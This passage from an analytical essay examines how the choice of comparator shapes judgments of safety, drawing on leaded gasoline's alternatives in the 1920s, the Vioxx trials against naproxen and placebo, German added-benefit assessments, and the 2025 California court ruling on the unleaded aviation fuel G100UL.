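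The volume of alcohol is harder to calculate because Kovarik's figures for gasoline demand conflict. He reports Boyd's estimate that Americans used 8.3 billion gallons a year in 1921, but also Boyd's statement that 900 million gallons of benzene would replace a fifth of the supply, which implies a total of only 4.5 billion. Two accounts of a 1923 sales forecast by Midgley also conflict. In one, a fifth of the market is two billion gallons, which implies a total of 10 billion. In the other, GM would earn $36 million by making three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, which implies a total of 6 billion.

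The lower figures are more plausible. The country was using about 330 million barrels of oil a year in 1919, or 13.9 billion gallons at 42 gallons to the barrel. Before cracking was widespread, refiners would have had to turn 60 percent of that oil into gasoline to make 8.3 billion gallons, compared with 32 percent to make 4.5 billion. Oil use was growing quickly, so this check is rough, but 8.3 billion looks too high for 1921. The table gives results for both.

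| Alcohol needed for a 20 percent blend | If demand is 4.5 billion gallons | If demand is 8.3 billion gallons |
|---|---|---|
| In all gasoline | 900 million gallons | 1,660 million gallons |
| Compared with output in 1921 | 9 times | 17 times |
| In a fifth of gasoline | 180 million gallons | 332 million gallons |
| Compared with output in 1921 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

Farmers could have grown enough grain for a national alcohol-gasoline blend, but distillers could not have processed it in 1925. During the Second World War, the country added more than 600 million gallons of yearly alcohol capacity to its pre-war peak of about 100 million. Even that total would have fallen short of the 900 million gallons needed to blend all gasoline at the lower estimate of demand.

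Starting with a smaller share of the market was more feasible. In 1923, Midgley forecast that leaded gasoline would take at least a fifth of the market. An alcohol blend could have served that share with two or three times the alcohol output of 1921. Lead took until the late 1930s to reach nearly 90 percent of American gasoline, so an alcohol industry would have had more than a decade to grow to the same share.

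The potential supply of benzene was smaller. All the coal mined in 1920 could have yielded about 900 million gallons. In a 40 percent blend, that would have made 2.25 billion gallons of fuel, or half the lower estimate of demand. But no single substitute had to supply the whole market. Some refiners could have used benzene and others alcohol, while those with suitable crude oil or cracking equipment might have needed neither.

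### What refiners sold without lead

There is also evidence from the time for the third comparison, with what would have happened anyway, because Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline while the committee worked. It resumed sales in the spring of 1926.

In September 1925, during this pause, Howard wrote to Kettering that three kinds of substitutes for leaded gasoline were on the market: cracked gasoline, gasoline from certain crude oils, and benzene blends. He thought the first two did not resist knock well enough to justify the three-cent premium drivers paid for Ethyl, but he rated the benzene blends "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline. Standard Oil's own benzene blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it.

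If GM had never sold lead, at least some drivers in 1925 would have bought another antiknock fuel. Their share, q, would probably have grown as refining improved. The memo does not establish that everyone could have switched, or at what price.

Service stations in the Midwest tried selling alcohol blends during the 1930s, when corn was very cheap. Stations in Ames, Iowa, sold a 10 percent blend for 17 cents a gallon, the same price as leaded gasoline. By 1937, some 2,000 stations were selling a blend called Agrol. It cost dealers about a penny more per gallon to handle than leaded gasoline, and they lost interest once the novelty wore off. The plant that made Agrol closed in 1939. Its managers complained of sabotage by the oil industry, but the extra handling cost alone might have been enough to make the business fail.

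Ethyl also held the alternatives back. By the late 1930s it licensed about 10,000 of the country's 12,000 wholesale fuel dealers to carry its products. According to Kovarik, it refused to license dealers who cut prices or put alcohol or benzene in their other fuels. The Justice Department sued, and in 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against the company. The rarity of these blends by then is therefore weak evidence that lead was the better choice, since Ethyl had helped to suppress them.

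### The industry's answer to Kovarik

In a stipulation for that lawsuit, Ethyl acknowledged that refiners could also get high antiknock values with benzene and alcohol. It said that benzene was too scarce for wide use and that alcohol, though common as a fuel abroad, was relatively new in the United States. This is a better defense than Midgley's because Ethyl disputed only whether the alternatives were practical. Its admission that they worked contradicts what Midgley told the chemists in 1925.

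Companies that developed leaded gasoline have rejected the work of Kovarik and the journalist Jamie Kitman, who made a similar case in *The Nation* in 2000. They call it a "distorted interpretation" of events and documents that had long been public. Kovarik replies that nearly all the original documents were kept from the public until 1991. He adds that when companies handed over tens of thousands more for a lawsuit in 2002, the court sealed them at the industry's request.

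Kovarik has argued for alcohol fuel in other work, and he chose which letters to quote. He says in his online guide to the sources, *Ethyl leaded gasoline and alternatives*, that nobody can understand the history of leaded gasoline without the history of its alternatives. His evidence that GM knew of other antiknock agents is strong because it includes published papers, patents and a contract, which anyone can check. His evidence that those agents could have replaced lead is weaker because it depends on prices and supplies that he gives only in part, and on conflicting demand figures.

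### The price of lead's advantage in 1985

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later estimated what lead was worth in its analysis for a March 1985 rule, which ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 grams by the start of 1986. That analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), measured lead's benefit against other ways of raising octane. It used a model of the refining industry to estimate how much more refiners would spend to reach the same octane by other means, rather than what gasoline with a lower octane number would cost drivers.

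Refiners could process gasoline further to rearrange its molecules, or add alcohols or a manganese compound called MMT. Each cost more than lead "at the margin", meaning for the last few points of octane. Refiners use their cheapest methods first, so lead could be the cheapest source of those last points even though refining supplied most of the octane. The extra cost of refining made up virtually all of the rule's cost to society.

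When it announced the rule, EPA (1985) predicted almost a million fewer cases of high blood lead between 1985 and 1992, and savings of about $6 billion over those years from lower medical costs, less pollution and less vehicle maintenance. Some of the savings would go to drivers, because lead corroded their exhaust systems and spark plugs, as it had in the 1920s.

The announcement gives no refining cost to subtract from the $6 billion, but its figures can be used to estimate the cost that would cancel the savings. The agency expected refiners to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988 under the old limit. At 1.10 grams per gallon, that is about 32 billion gallons. Savings of $6 billion over eight years average $750 million a year, or about 2.3 cents per gallon. On these figures, lead was worth keeping only if the substitutes added more than about 2.3 cents to the cost of a gallon. This threshold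 is rough because sales of leaded gasoline were falling. It would be higher if it included heart disease, which the agency left out because it was not yet ready to rely on new studies linking lead to high blood pressure in men.

This estimate does not show what was feasible in 1925, when replacing lead would have been harder in some respects and easier in others. It would have been harder because refiners in 1985 had equipment that did not exist sixty years earlier, and the agency was confident that they could meet the new limit with what they already had. Refiners in 1985 also did not have to give up lead completely. The agency put off a full ban partly because some older engines might need a little lead to protect their valve seats.

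In other respects, switching to an alternative would have been easier in 1925 than later. Lead cost several times as much per pound in 1925 as it did by 1937, so the price gap between it and the alternatives was smaller. Few car owners or refiners yet depended on it. Henderson warned in April 1925 that large numbers of cars that could run only on leaded gasoline would be on the road before the public and the government understood the danger.

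## Vioxx and the choice of comparison drug

Merck tested its painkiller Vioxx against a rival drug in a trial of more than 8,000 patients, whereas nobody in the 1920s gave the public a fair test of leaded gasoline against its rivals. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach ulcers but more heart attacks than those on the other drug. For the next four years, doctors argued over whether Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks or the other drug had prevented them.

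Vioxx (rofecoxib) is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs work by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX. One form, COX-2, helps produce pain and inflammation, while another, COX-1, helps protect the stomach lining. Older NSAIDs block both, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that each year these problems put more than 100,000 Americans in the hospital and killed 16,500.

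Because Vioxx blocks only COX-2, Merck expected it to relieve pain about as well as older NSAIDs with less damage to the stomach. In the notation used earlier, Merck claimed that the drug's harm, H_p, was smaller than the alternative's, H_a, not that its benefit, B_p, was greater than B_a. Its case therefore depended from the start on a comparison with other drugs.

### The VIGOR trial

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 with the same stomach warning that all NSAIDs carried. Merck had already begun a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to get that warning removed. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take 50 mg of Vioxx or 1,000 mg of naproxen a day and followed them for a median of nine months.

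Naproxen was the *comparator*, the treatment that a trial drug is compared with. In a briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck said it chose naproxen because it was the most widely used NSAID for rheumatoid arthritis in many countries, patients needed to take it only twice a day, and Merck had already compared Vioxx with three other NSAIDs. The doses made it harder for Vioxx to appear safer for the stomach, because the Vioxx group took twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, while the naproxen group took only two-thirds of the maximum dose.

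The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. The table compares their harms per 100 patient-years, equivalent to 100 patients taking the drug for a year.

| Events per 100 patient-years | Vioxx | Naproxen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events in the upper gut | 2.08 | 4.49 | −2.41 |
| Complicated cases among these, such as major bleeding | 0.59 | 1.37 | −0.78 |
| Serious events caused by blood clots | 1.67 | 0.70 | +0.97 |
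| Heart attacks | 0.74 | 0.15 | +0.59 |
| Serious adverse events of any kind | 14.48 | 11.97 | +2.51 |

The last row comes from *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, by Li, the FDA's statistician. The clot events include heart attacks, strokes and clots in the limbs. Deaths from cardiovascular causes were about equal in the two groups.

Bombardier and colleagues calculated that 41 patients would have to take Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year to spare one of them an upper-gut event. By the same method, there would be one additional serious clot for every 103 patients. The benefit outweighs the harm if a clot is less than about 2.5 times as bad as the average upper-gut event (2.41/0.97). But most of the upper-gut events were uncomplicated ulcers. If only the complicated ones count, the benefit outweighs the harm only if a clot is less than 0.8 times as bad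 as a major bleed or a perforated stomach.

Kirchner repeated the figure of 41 in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, and commented that the choice "comes down to economics", because the drugs worked equally well and Vioxx cost much more. That would be true only if price and the effect on the stomach were the only differences between the drugs.

The published article also understated the difference in heart attacks. It reported them in 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen, while Merck's briefing for the FDA listed 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, or 0.5 percent, and 4 on naproxen. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern about three heart attacks missing from the article, all in the Vioxx group. The researchers replied that these had happened after the trial's cutoff date for cardiovascular events. That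 date was a month earlier than the cutoff for stomach events, so the trial counted stomach events, on which Vioxx did better than naproxen, for a month longer than heart attacks, on which it did worse.

The omission affected the advice doctors took from the article. Bombardier and colleagues reported that 4 percent of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke and should have been taking aspirin, and that heart attack rates among the rest did not differ significantly between the drugs. A doctor could infer that Vioxx was safe for patients without such a history. But when Li looked at all confirmed clot events among the other 96 percent, patients on Vioxx still had 1.89 times the risk of those on the comparison drug (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 3.45).

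### The naproxen argument

Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had done no harm. This was biologically plausible. Blood cells called platelets use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clotting. Naproxen blocks COX-1, so it might prevent clots as aspirin does. But it was also plausible that Vioxx had caused harm. Blood vessels use COX-2 to make a substance that discourages clotting. Vioxx reduces this substance without reducing the one that promotes clotting, so it might make clots more likely. In its briefing, Merck acknowledged this theoretical risk and that VIGOR alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

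Merck had three kinds of evidence for its view:

- In laboratory tests, naproxen suppressed platelets about as much as aspirin does, and for the whole time between doses. Ibuprofen and diclofenac had weaker or shorter effects.
- VIGOR patients on naproxen had about twice as much bruising and 3.5 times as many nosebleeds as those on Vioxx, as one would expect from a drug that hinders clotting.
- In Merck's other trials, patients on Vioxx did not have significantly more clots than patients on a placebo or on NSAIDs other than naproxen.

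The third kind was the most important, because only a comparison with something other than naproxen could show whether Vioxx was harmful, but it was weak. Merck's completed osteoarthritis trials included only 127 patient-years on a placebo. At the rate of clots seen on naproxen in VIGOR, researchers would expect about one event in that time, too few to reveal a doubling of risk. Merck had more placebo data from two trials in patients with early Alzheimer's disease, but the patients on Vioxx in those trials took half the VIGOR dose. In the osteoarthritis trials that compared Vioxx with other NSAIDs, diclofenac accounted for 69 percent of comparator use. Later research found that diclofenac is about as bad for the heart as drugs like Vioxx, so a comparison with it could make Vioxx look safe even if it was hazardous.

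For Merck's explanation to be right, naproxen would also have had to be more protective than aspirin, or chance would have had to exaggerate its effect in VIGOR. The Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration found in 2002 that aspirin and similar drugs reduce heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths in high-risk patients by about a quarter. In VIGOR, naproxen patients had 49 percent fewer such events than Vioxx patients. The confidence interval ran from 9 to 71 percent, so an effect the size of aspirin's was possible.

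Evidence from ordinary medical practice was mixed. *A world without Vioxx* (Simon and Strand, 2004) describes early studies that seemed to support a protective effect of naproxen and others that found none. In a study of about 1.4 million patients of the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, those on naproxen had a slightly higher risk of clots. Doctors don't prescribe these drugs at random, so small differences like this may reflect differences between the patients rather than effects of the drugs.

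### When the cause matters to a patient

The dispute was about how many clots patients would have had without either drug, which VIGOR did not measure. The table shows what follows from three guesses at that number.

| Explanation | Clots per 100 patient-years on neither drug | Vioxx compared with naproxen | Vioxx compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naproxen protects and Vioxx is neutral | 1.67 | +0.97 | 0 |
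| Each accounts for about half the gap | 1.19 | +0.97 | +0.48 |
| Vioxx harms and naproxen is neutral | 0.70 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

A patient choosing between the two drugs only needs the third column, which is the same in every row. Her risk is higher on Vioxx than on naproxen by about one serious clot per 100 patient-years, and it doesn't matter to her whether Vioxx causes the extra clots or naproxen prevents them. Merck's argument was therefore no reason for her to prefer Vioxx, even if it was correct.

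The last column matters to a patient who cannot take naproxen, perhaps because it upsets her stomach. If Merck was right, Vioxx would relieve her pain without adding to her risk of a heart attack. If not, she would have to decide whether the relief was worth up to 0.97 additional clots per 100 patient-years. She is like the 10 patients who get nothing from the alternative in the invented example of users who differ, so the right baseline for her is taking neither drug.

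Merck's defense also used two baselines. The company compared Vioxx with naproxen to claim fewer ulcers, and with taking neither drug to claim no additional heart attacks. Compared with naproxen on both outcomes, Vioxx prevented ulcers but added heart attacks. If the baseline is taking neither drug, Vioxx added no heart attacks on Merck's theory, but it also prevented no ulcers, because people who take no NSAID don't get ulcers from one.

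The wording of the results shifted in the same way. Bombardier and colleagues reported a relative risk of 0.5 for stomach events on Vioxx compared with naproxen. For heart attacks they reversed the comparison and reported a relative risk of 0.2 on naproxen compared with Vioxx. Merck's briefing likewise described a 58 percent lower risk of clots on naproxen, while Li described the same result as a risk 2.37 times as high on Vioxx. Both statements are accurate, but Merck's makes the difference look like a benefit of naproxen rather than a danger of Vioxx.

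### The comparison with a placebo

The best evidence came from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial Merck had designed to test whether three years of Vioxx would prevent growths in the large bowel from coming back. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 patients to 25 mg of Vioxx a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, or to a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clot event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, so Vioxx nearly doubled the risk (confidence interval for the ratio 1.19 to 3.11). On September 30, 2004, the researchers stopped the trial about two months early and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

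A placebo cannot protect the heart, so naproxen could not explain this result. The placebo comparison therefore exposed a harm that the comparison with naproxen had left open to dispute. APPROVe also gave an estimate of the added risk for patients who cannot take naproxen. Vioxx added 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, or about one for every 139 people who took it for a year.

Bresalier and colleagues originally wrote that the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. That would have reassured people who had used Vioxx briefly. In 2006 the journal published a correction withdrawing the claim. The researchers had not used the statistical test their article described, and the correct test did not show a significant change in the relative risk over time.

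Later evidence covers many more patients. *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, 2013) combined data from 280 trials comparing NSAIDs with a placebo and 474 trials comparing one NSAID with another. Coxibs, such as Vioxx, are NSAIDs that mainly block COX-2.

| Risk relative to placebo | Major vascular events | Serious upper-gut complications |
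|---|---|---|
| Coxibs | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| Diclofenac | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Naproxen | 0.93 | 4.22 |

The figure of 0.93 for naproxen has a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.27, so naproxen may protect the heart a little, do nothing or do slight harm. It is unlikely to have halved the risk in VIGOR, and Vioxx itself probably caused much of the difference. The risk of stomach complications on coxibs was 43 percent of the risk on naproxen, the same as for complicated events in VIGOR. Merck was right about the advantage it set out to prove, but coxibs still caused more stomach complications than a placebo. Vioxx was therefore safer for the stomach only in comparison with another NSAID.

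Even after the APPROVe result, experts disagreed about whether anyone should be able to take Vioxx. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that its benefits outweighed its risks for some patients, but Merck never put the drug back on the market. The committee may have split because its members had different patients in mind. For someone who does well on naproxen, switching to Vioxx means a lower risk of ulcers but a higher risk of clots. Someone whom no other drug has helped might reasonably accept a risk of one in 139 each year to be free of severe pain.

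### Naproxen with stomach protection

For some patients, a better alternative than naproxen alone was naproxen with a drug that protects the stomach, such as a proton-pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid. VIGOR could not test this combination because it excluded patients who needed such drugs at full strength.

Patients who had already had an ulcer or a bleed are the most likely to need protection, and Li's figures show that they also gained the most from Vioxx in VIGOR. Among these 630 patients, there were 15.33 new upper-gut events per 100 patient-years on naproxen and 6.72 on Vioxx, a difference of 8.61. Among everyone else, the difference was 1.95. The largest benefit was therefore in the patients for whom the comparison drug, unprotected naproxen, was the least suitable alternative.

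Patients had 4.49 upper-gut events per 100 patient-years on naproxen and 2.08 on Vioxx. A second drug taken with naproxen would have removed Vioxx's advantage in the upper gut if it prevented more than about 54 percent of the upper-gut events on naproxen (1 − 2.08/4.49), and patients would still have had fewer clots than on Vioxx.

Evidence for such protection existed before VIGOR began. *Misoprostol Reduces Serious Gastrointestinal Complications* (Silverstein and colleagues, 1995) reported a trial in 8,843 rheumatoid arthritis patients taking NSAIDs. Misoprostol, which replaces some of the stomach's natural protection, reduced serious complications by about 40 percent, less than the 57 percent reduction in complicated events on Vioxx. Many patients also stopped taking misoprostol because it caused diarrhea.

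Proton-pump inhibitors are easier to tolerate. Simon and Strand wrote that adding one to an older NSAID lowers the risk in the upper gut to the level seen with coxibs. They warned that the inhibitor does not protect the lower gut, where NSAIDs can also cause ulcers and bleeding. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had about half as much bleeding there as patients on naproxen. Simon and Strand recommended coxibs for patients at high risk of stomach problems. Both had consulted for Pfizer, which sold a competing coxib, celecoxib.

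Combining naproxen with the proton-pump inhibitor omeprazole was a real option in 1999 by the feasibility test described earlier. Both drugs were on sale, and doctors knew their main hazards. Cost was less clearly in the combination's favor, because omeprazole was still under patent and patients would have had to pay for two drugs.

No large trial compared the combination with Vioxx before Merck withdrew it. The nearest evidence comes from trials with celecoxib:

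| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Main stomach result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 2005 | 242 with past ulcer complications | Celecoxib alone; naproxen with a proton-pump inhibitor | Complications returned in 3.7 percent and 6.3 percent |
| CONCERN, 2017 | 514 with past bleeding who also needed aspirin | Celecoxib or naproxen, both with a proton-pump inhibitor | Bleeding returned in 5.6 percent and 12.3 percent |
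| PRECISION, 2016 | 24,081 at raised risk of heart disease | Celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen, all with a proton-pump inhibitor | 29 percent lower risk of gut events on celecoxib than on naproxen |

The trial by Lai and colleagues comes closest to the choice Vioxx patients faced, a coxib alone or naproxen with stomach protection, but it was too small to show whether the difference between 3.7 and 6.3 percent was real. In the other two trials, patients on celecoxib also received a proton-pump inhibitor. Those trials show that naproxen with protection is not as gentle on the stomach as a coxib with the same protection, but they don't show how it compares with a coxib alone.

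CONCERN and PRECISION also measured cardiovascular harm. In CONCERN, 4.4 percent of patients on celecoxib and 5.5 percent on naproxen had a serious cardiovascular event within 18 months, but the trial was too small to rule out an important difference in either direction. In PRECISION, by Nissen and colleagues, 2.3 percent of patients on celecoxib and 2.5 percent on naproxen had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes.

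This suggests that the best alternative to Vioxx for some patients may have been another coxib, taken with a proton-pump inhibitor. But the PRECISION result applies to low doses of celecoxib. Patients took an average of 209 mg a day, and for regulatory reasons most could not take more than 200 mg, while doctors could raise the dose of the other two drugs. More than two-thirds of the patients also stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to make any two treatments look alike. NEJM Clinician reports that in an earlier trial of celecoxib to prevent bowel growths, 2.3 percent of patients taking 400 mg a day had a serious cardiovascular event or died of one, compared with 1 percent of those on a placebo.

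None of these trials can show that Vioxx was safe, because celecoxib is a different molecule and blocks COX-2 less selectively. Simon and Strand noted that Vioxx also raised blood pressure more than celecoxib did and stayed in the body longer. The trial results came years after 1999, so they can't establish what Merck should have known then. But they make it harder to claim that naproxen with stomach protection was better than every coxib for every patient.

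### Added benefit in Germany and the European Union

Merck itself chose naproxen as the comparison drug. Li objected that one NSAID may not represent the whole class, and that beating naproxen would justify a claim against all NSAIDs only if naproxen were the gentlest on the stomach. Nobody had shown that it was. In Merck's earlier trials, patients on other NSAIDs had 2.68 upper-gut events per 100 patient-years, not far above the 2.08 on Vioxx in VIGOR. The comparison is only suggestive, because the patients in the earlier trials had a different kind of arthritis from those in VIGOR, but it shows why a regulator might not want to let the company choose the comparator.

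Since 2011, Germany has taken that choice away from companies when it sets drug prices. A drug still doesn't have to outperform another drug to be approved, but when it reaches the German market, the federal committee mentioned earlier names the appropriate comparator and judges whether the drug has an "added benefit" over it, which corresponds to incremental benefit. The company has to supply the evidence, and if it has none, the committee treats the added benefit as unproven. The drug stays on sale, but health insurers generally won't pay more for it than for the comparator.

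Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2019), in *New drugs: where did we go wrong and what can we do better?*, summarized the results for 216 drugs that entered the German market between 2011 and 2017. All three worked for the institute that assesses the evidence for the committee. They reported a major or considerable added benefit for 25 percent of the drugs and a minor or unquantifiable one for 16 percent. For 58 percent, the evidence did not prove any added benefit over standard care.

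The 58 percent includes drugs that showed no advantage in a good trial and drugs that companies never tested against the right comparator, so some of them may be better than older drugs. The second problem has probably grown, since Glaus and colleagues found that appropriate comparisons have declined. The German rules also require the committee to presume that many drugs for rare diseases have an added benefit until their sales pass a threshold.

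EU countries began sharing this work in January 2025. Under a 2021 regulation, experts from the member states jointly assess the clinical evidence for new cancer drugs and for gene and cell therapies. The joint assessments will extend to drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and, in 2030, to all other new medicines that go through the EU's central approval procedure. The joint report describes how a drug compares with its alternatives, but each country still decides whether the difference is an added benefit and what to pay for the drug.

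Standard treatment differs between countries, so a company may have to compare one drug with several others, and it will rarely have run a trial against each. It can try to fill the gaps with *indirect comparisons*. If one trial tested drug A against a placebo and another tested drug B against a placebo, analysts can estimate how A would do against B. The estimate is reliable only if the two trials had similar patients and conditions. Li's comparison of the rates in VIGOR and Merck's earlier trials was even more vulnerable to differences between trials, because it did not use a shared placebo group.

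An outside body can also choose a comparator that suits its own interests. The German committee includes representatives of the insurers that pay for drugs, and a cheap comparator helps them bargain for a lower price. In 2011 Boehringer Ingelheim compared its diabetes drug linagliptin with sitagliptin, a recent drug that works in the same way. The committee had asked for a comparison with older, cheaper diabetes drugs and found no proof of added benefit. The company kept linagliptin off the German market. Doctors used all of these comparison treatments, and each side chose the one that served it financially.

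### Favorable comparators

A company can make its product look better by comparing it with a weak alternative or by using a good alternative badly. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared these and other newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Drug companies had paid for 33 of them. In 90 percent of the sponsored studies, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

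The three drugs cannot all be better than one another for the same patients and purposes. Heres and colleagues identified several ways a sponsor could have influenced the outcome, including the doses, the choice of patients, the statistical methods and the wording of the results. They could not establish how much each contributed. Part of the pattern may be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for trials it expects to win.

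The comparison drug's dose is among the easiest features of a trial to manipulate. A low dose makes the drug look ineffective, and a high dose gives it more side effects. *Atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* (Geddes et al., 2000) reviewed trials of newer schizophrenia drugs against older ones and found that much of the newer drugs' apparent advantage came from trials with high doses of the older drug. When patients took no more than 12 mg of haloperidol a day, or an equivalent dose of another older drug, the newer drugs were no more effective and no better tolerated overall, although they still caused fewer movement problems.

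Painkillers had done well in their makers' own trials long before Vioxx. *A Study of Manufacturer-Supported Trials of Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs in the Treatment of Arthritis* (Rochon et al., 1994) examined 56 comparisons. The sponsor's drug came out better in 29 percent and about equal in the rest. Where the doses were not equivalent, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose, which would help it relieve pain.

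Merck also gave its own drug at the higher dose in VIGOR, but that trial mainly tested for harm to the stomach, so the higher dose worked against the company. The dose may also have made the harm to the heart easier to see. Other parts of the trial's design favored Merck. VIGOR left out patients who needed stomach protection, and its organizers stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped counting ulcers.

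A maker therefore has many more decisions to exploit when its drug has to beat an alternative than when it has to beat a placebo, which has no dose to set too low and no side effects to exaggerate. Where it is ethical to leave some patients untreated, a trial can remove some of this freedom by comparing three groups, given the new drug, the best existing treatment or a placebo. If the existing treatment does no better than the placebo, readers can suspect that the researchers used it badly. A placebo group in VIGOR would also have shown whether Vioxx or naproxen had changed the risk of heart attacks, but it would have meant leaving thousands of people with rheumatoid arthritis without an NSAID for months.

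## When a substitute counts as available and safer

For many hazardous products, people disagree about whether users could have obtained the substitute and whether it would have been safer. In the case of Vioxx, nobody doubted that patients could get naproxen.

### An unleaded fuel for small aircraft

The United States banned leaded gasoline for cars from 1996, but small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. They usually use 100LL ("100-octane low lead"), which may contain up to 0.56 grams of lead per liter, or about 2.1 grams per gallon. That is nearly twice what the EPA allowed in leaded gasoline for cars before its 1985 rule.

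According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), about 175,000 piston aircraft are in use, and in 2023 they burned about 180 million gallons of the leaded fuel 100LL. At the maximum lead concentration, that fuel would contain about 380 metric tons of lead.

In 2011, the Center for Environmental Health (CEH), an advocacy group, sued companies that sold the fuel in California. It relied on Proposition 65, a state law that requires businesses to warn people about exposure to dangerous chemicals. The parties settled in 2014. Under the Alameda County Superior Court's *Consent Judgment*, the companies agreed to sell the fuel with the least lead that was both "approved for aviation use" and "commercially available". A fuel was commercially available if a company could get it "on a consistent and sustained basis", on terms and in quantities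 "sufficient to meet demands of the customers". CEH had the burden of proving that a fuel qualified.

Ten years later, the Center for Environmental Health (CEH) thought it had found a substitute in G100UL, an unleaded fuel developed by General Aviation Modifications, Inc. The FAA had approved it for most piston aircraft, and the company that produced it said it could supply every distributor in California at a slightly higher price than 100LL. In January 2025, CEH asked the court to make 17 companies sell G100UL and to set the lead limit too low for them to keep selling 100LL in the state. In its *Reply Brief on behalf of CEH* (2025), CEH argued that G100UL met both conditions.

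On May 30, 2025, Judge S. Raj Chatterjee of Alameda County Superior Court issued the *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment*. He called the settlement's definition of "commercially available" circular because it uses those same words, and he adopted a stricter reading than CEH's.

| Phrase | CEH's reading | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for aviation use | The FAA has certified the fuel for particular aircraft | The FAA has approved the fuel for all types of aircraft |
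| Commercially available | Sellers can get enough of it on workable terms | Customers are also likely to want it, which requires general agreement in the industry that it is safe and compatible |

### The disputed facts about G100UL

The two sides disagreed about how many aircraft could not use the fuel. A manufacturers' association put the share at 17 percent, counting piston helicopters, light sport aircraft and experimental aircraft. GAMI put it at less than 3 percent, partly because, it said, the FAA allowed experimental aircraft to use G100UL. The FAA's later plan mostly supports GAMI on that point, since it leaves owners of experimental aircraft to decide which fuels are suitable.

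The court did not need to choose between the figures. Helicopters make up only about 1.5 percent of the fleet, but police and emergency crews depend on them, and the helicopters could not have refueled at an airport that sold only G100UL.

Many of the airports have a single tank for aviation gasoline. In the earlier example of a shortage, the best policy was for some users to switch while the rest kept the old product, but at a one-tank airport everyone has to buy the same fuel. The court put the cost of another tank at $300,000 to $900,000. If an airport sold 100,000 gallons of unleaded fuel a year and spread that cost over twenty years, the tank would add 15 to 45 cents per gallon, ignoring interest. If the airport needed the tank for only five years, until leaded fuel disappeared, it would add 60 cents to $1.80 per gallon.

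G100UL also lacked an industry standard. Refiners, engine makers and other companies normally review a new fuel's test data and agree on a specification through ASTM International, a standards body. GAMI instead wrote its own specification, which the FAA accepted. GAMI would not share technical information without a confidentiality agreement, and the test data it gave the FAA remained private. Piper, an aircraft manufacturer, told the court that it could not judge the fuel's safety without this information.

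Another manufacturer, Cirrus, reported that G100UL degraded the sealant in fuel tanks. Several pilots described leaks and bubbling paint. GAMI denied that its fuel had caused any of this. The court did not decide who was right, but it found that the concerns needed investigation and that owners would hesitate to use a fuel if manufacturers said it would void their warranties.

Under this reasoning, a substitute's availability depends partly on what other companies think of it. If manufacturers withhold approval, customers stay away, and the lack of customers then counts as evidence that the fuel is not available. CEH complained that the sellers wanted equipment manufacturers, rather than the FAA, to approve fuels, according to AVweb's *Environmental Group Disputes FBOs’ Fuel Claims*. CEH also suggested that the manufacturers had financial reasons to oppose G100UL. The court replied that GAMI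 and its producer had financial reasons to support the fuel, and that its opponents included competing manufacturers, trade groups and some pilots. GAMI had also made agreement harder to reach by keeping its data private.

A weaker part of the ruling is that it gave every seller the same answer. The settlement defined availability separately for each company, so a seller with a spare tank might have been able to sell G100UL even if its neighbor could not. But CEH had also asked for the lower lead limit, which made a partial switch harder to order. The companies argued in their brief, *Settling Defendants Opposition to Motion to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025), that the change would ground a significant part of the fleet, including aircraft that fight fires. That objection applies to removing 100LL but has little force against selling G100UL alongside it.

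The court was interpreting a contract, and it did not find that G100UL damages aircraft or that most aircraft cannot use it. It described the health hazards of leaded fuel as "undisputed and disturbing", but called the motion "premature" and left CEH free to try again.

### Unleaded aviation fuel since the ruling

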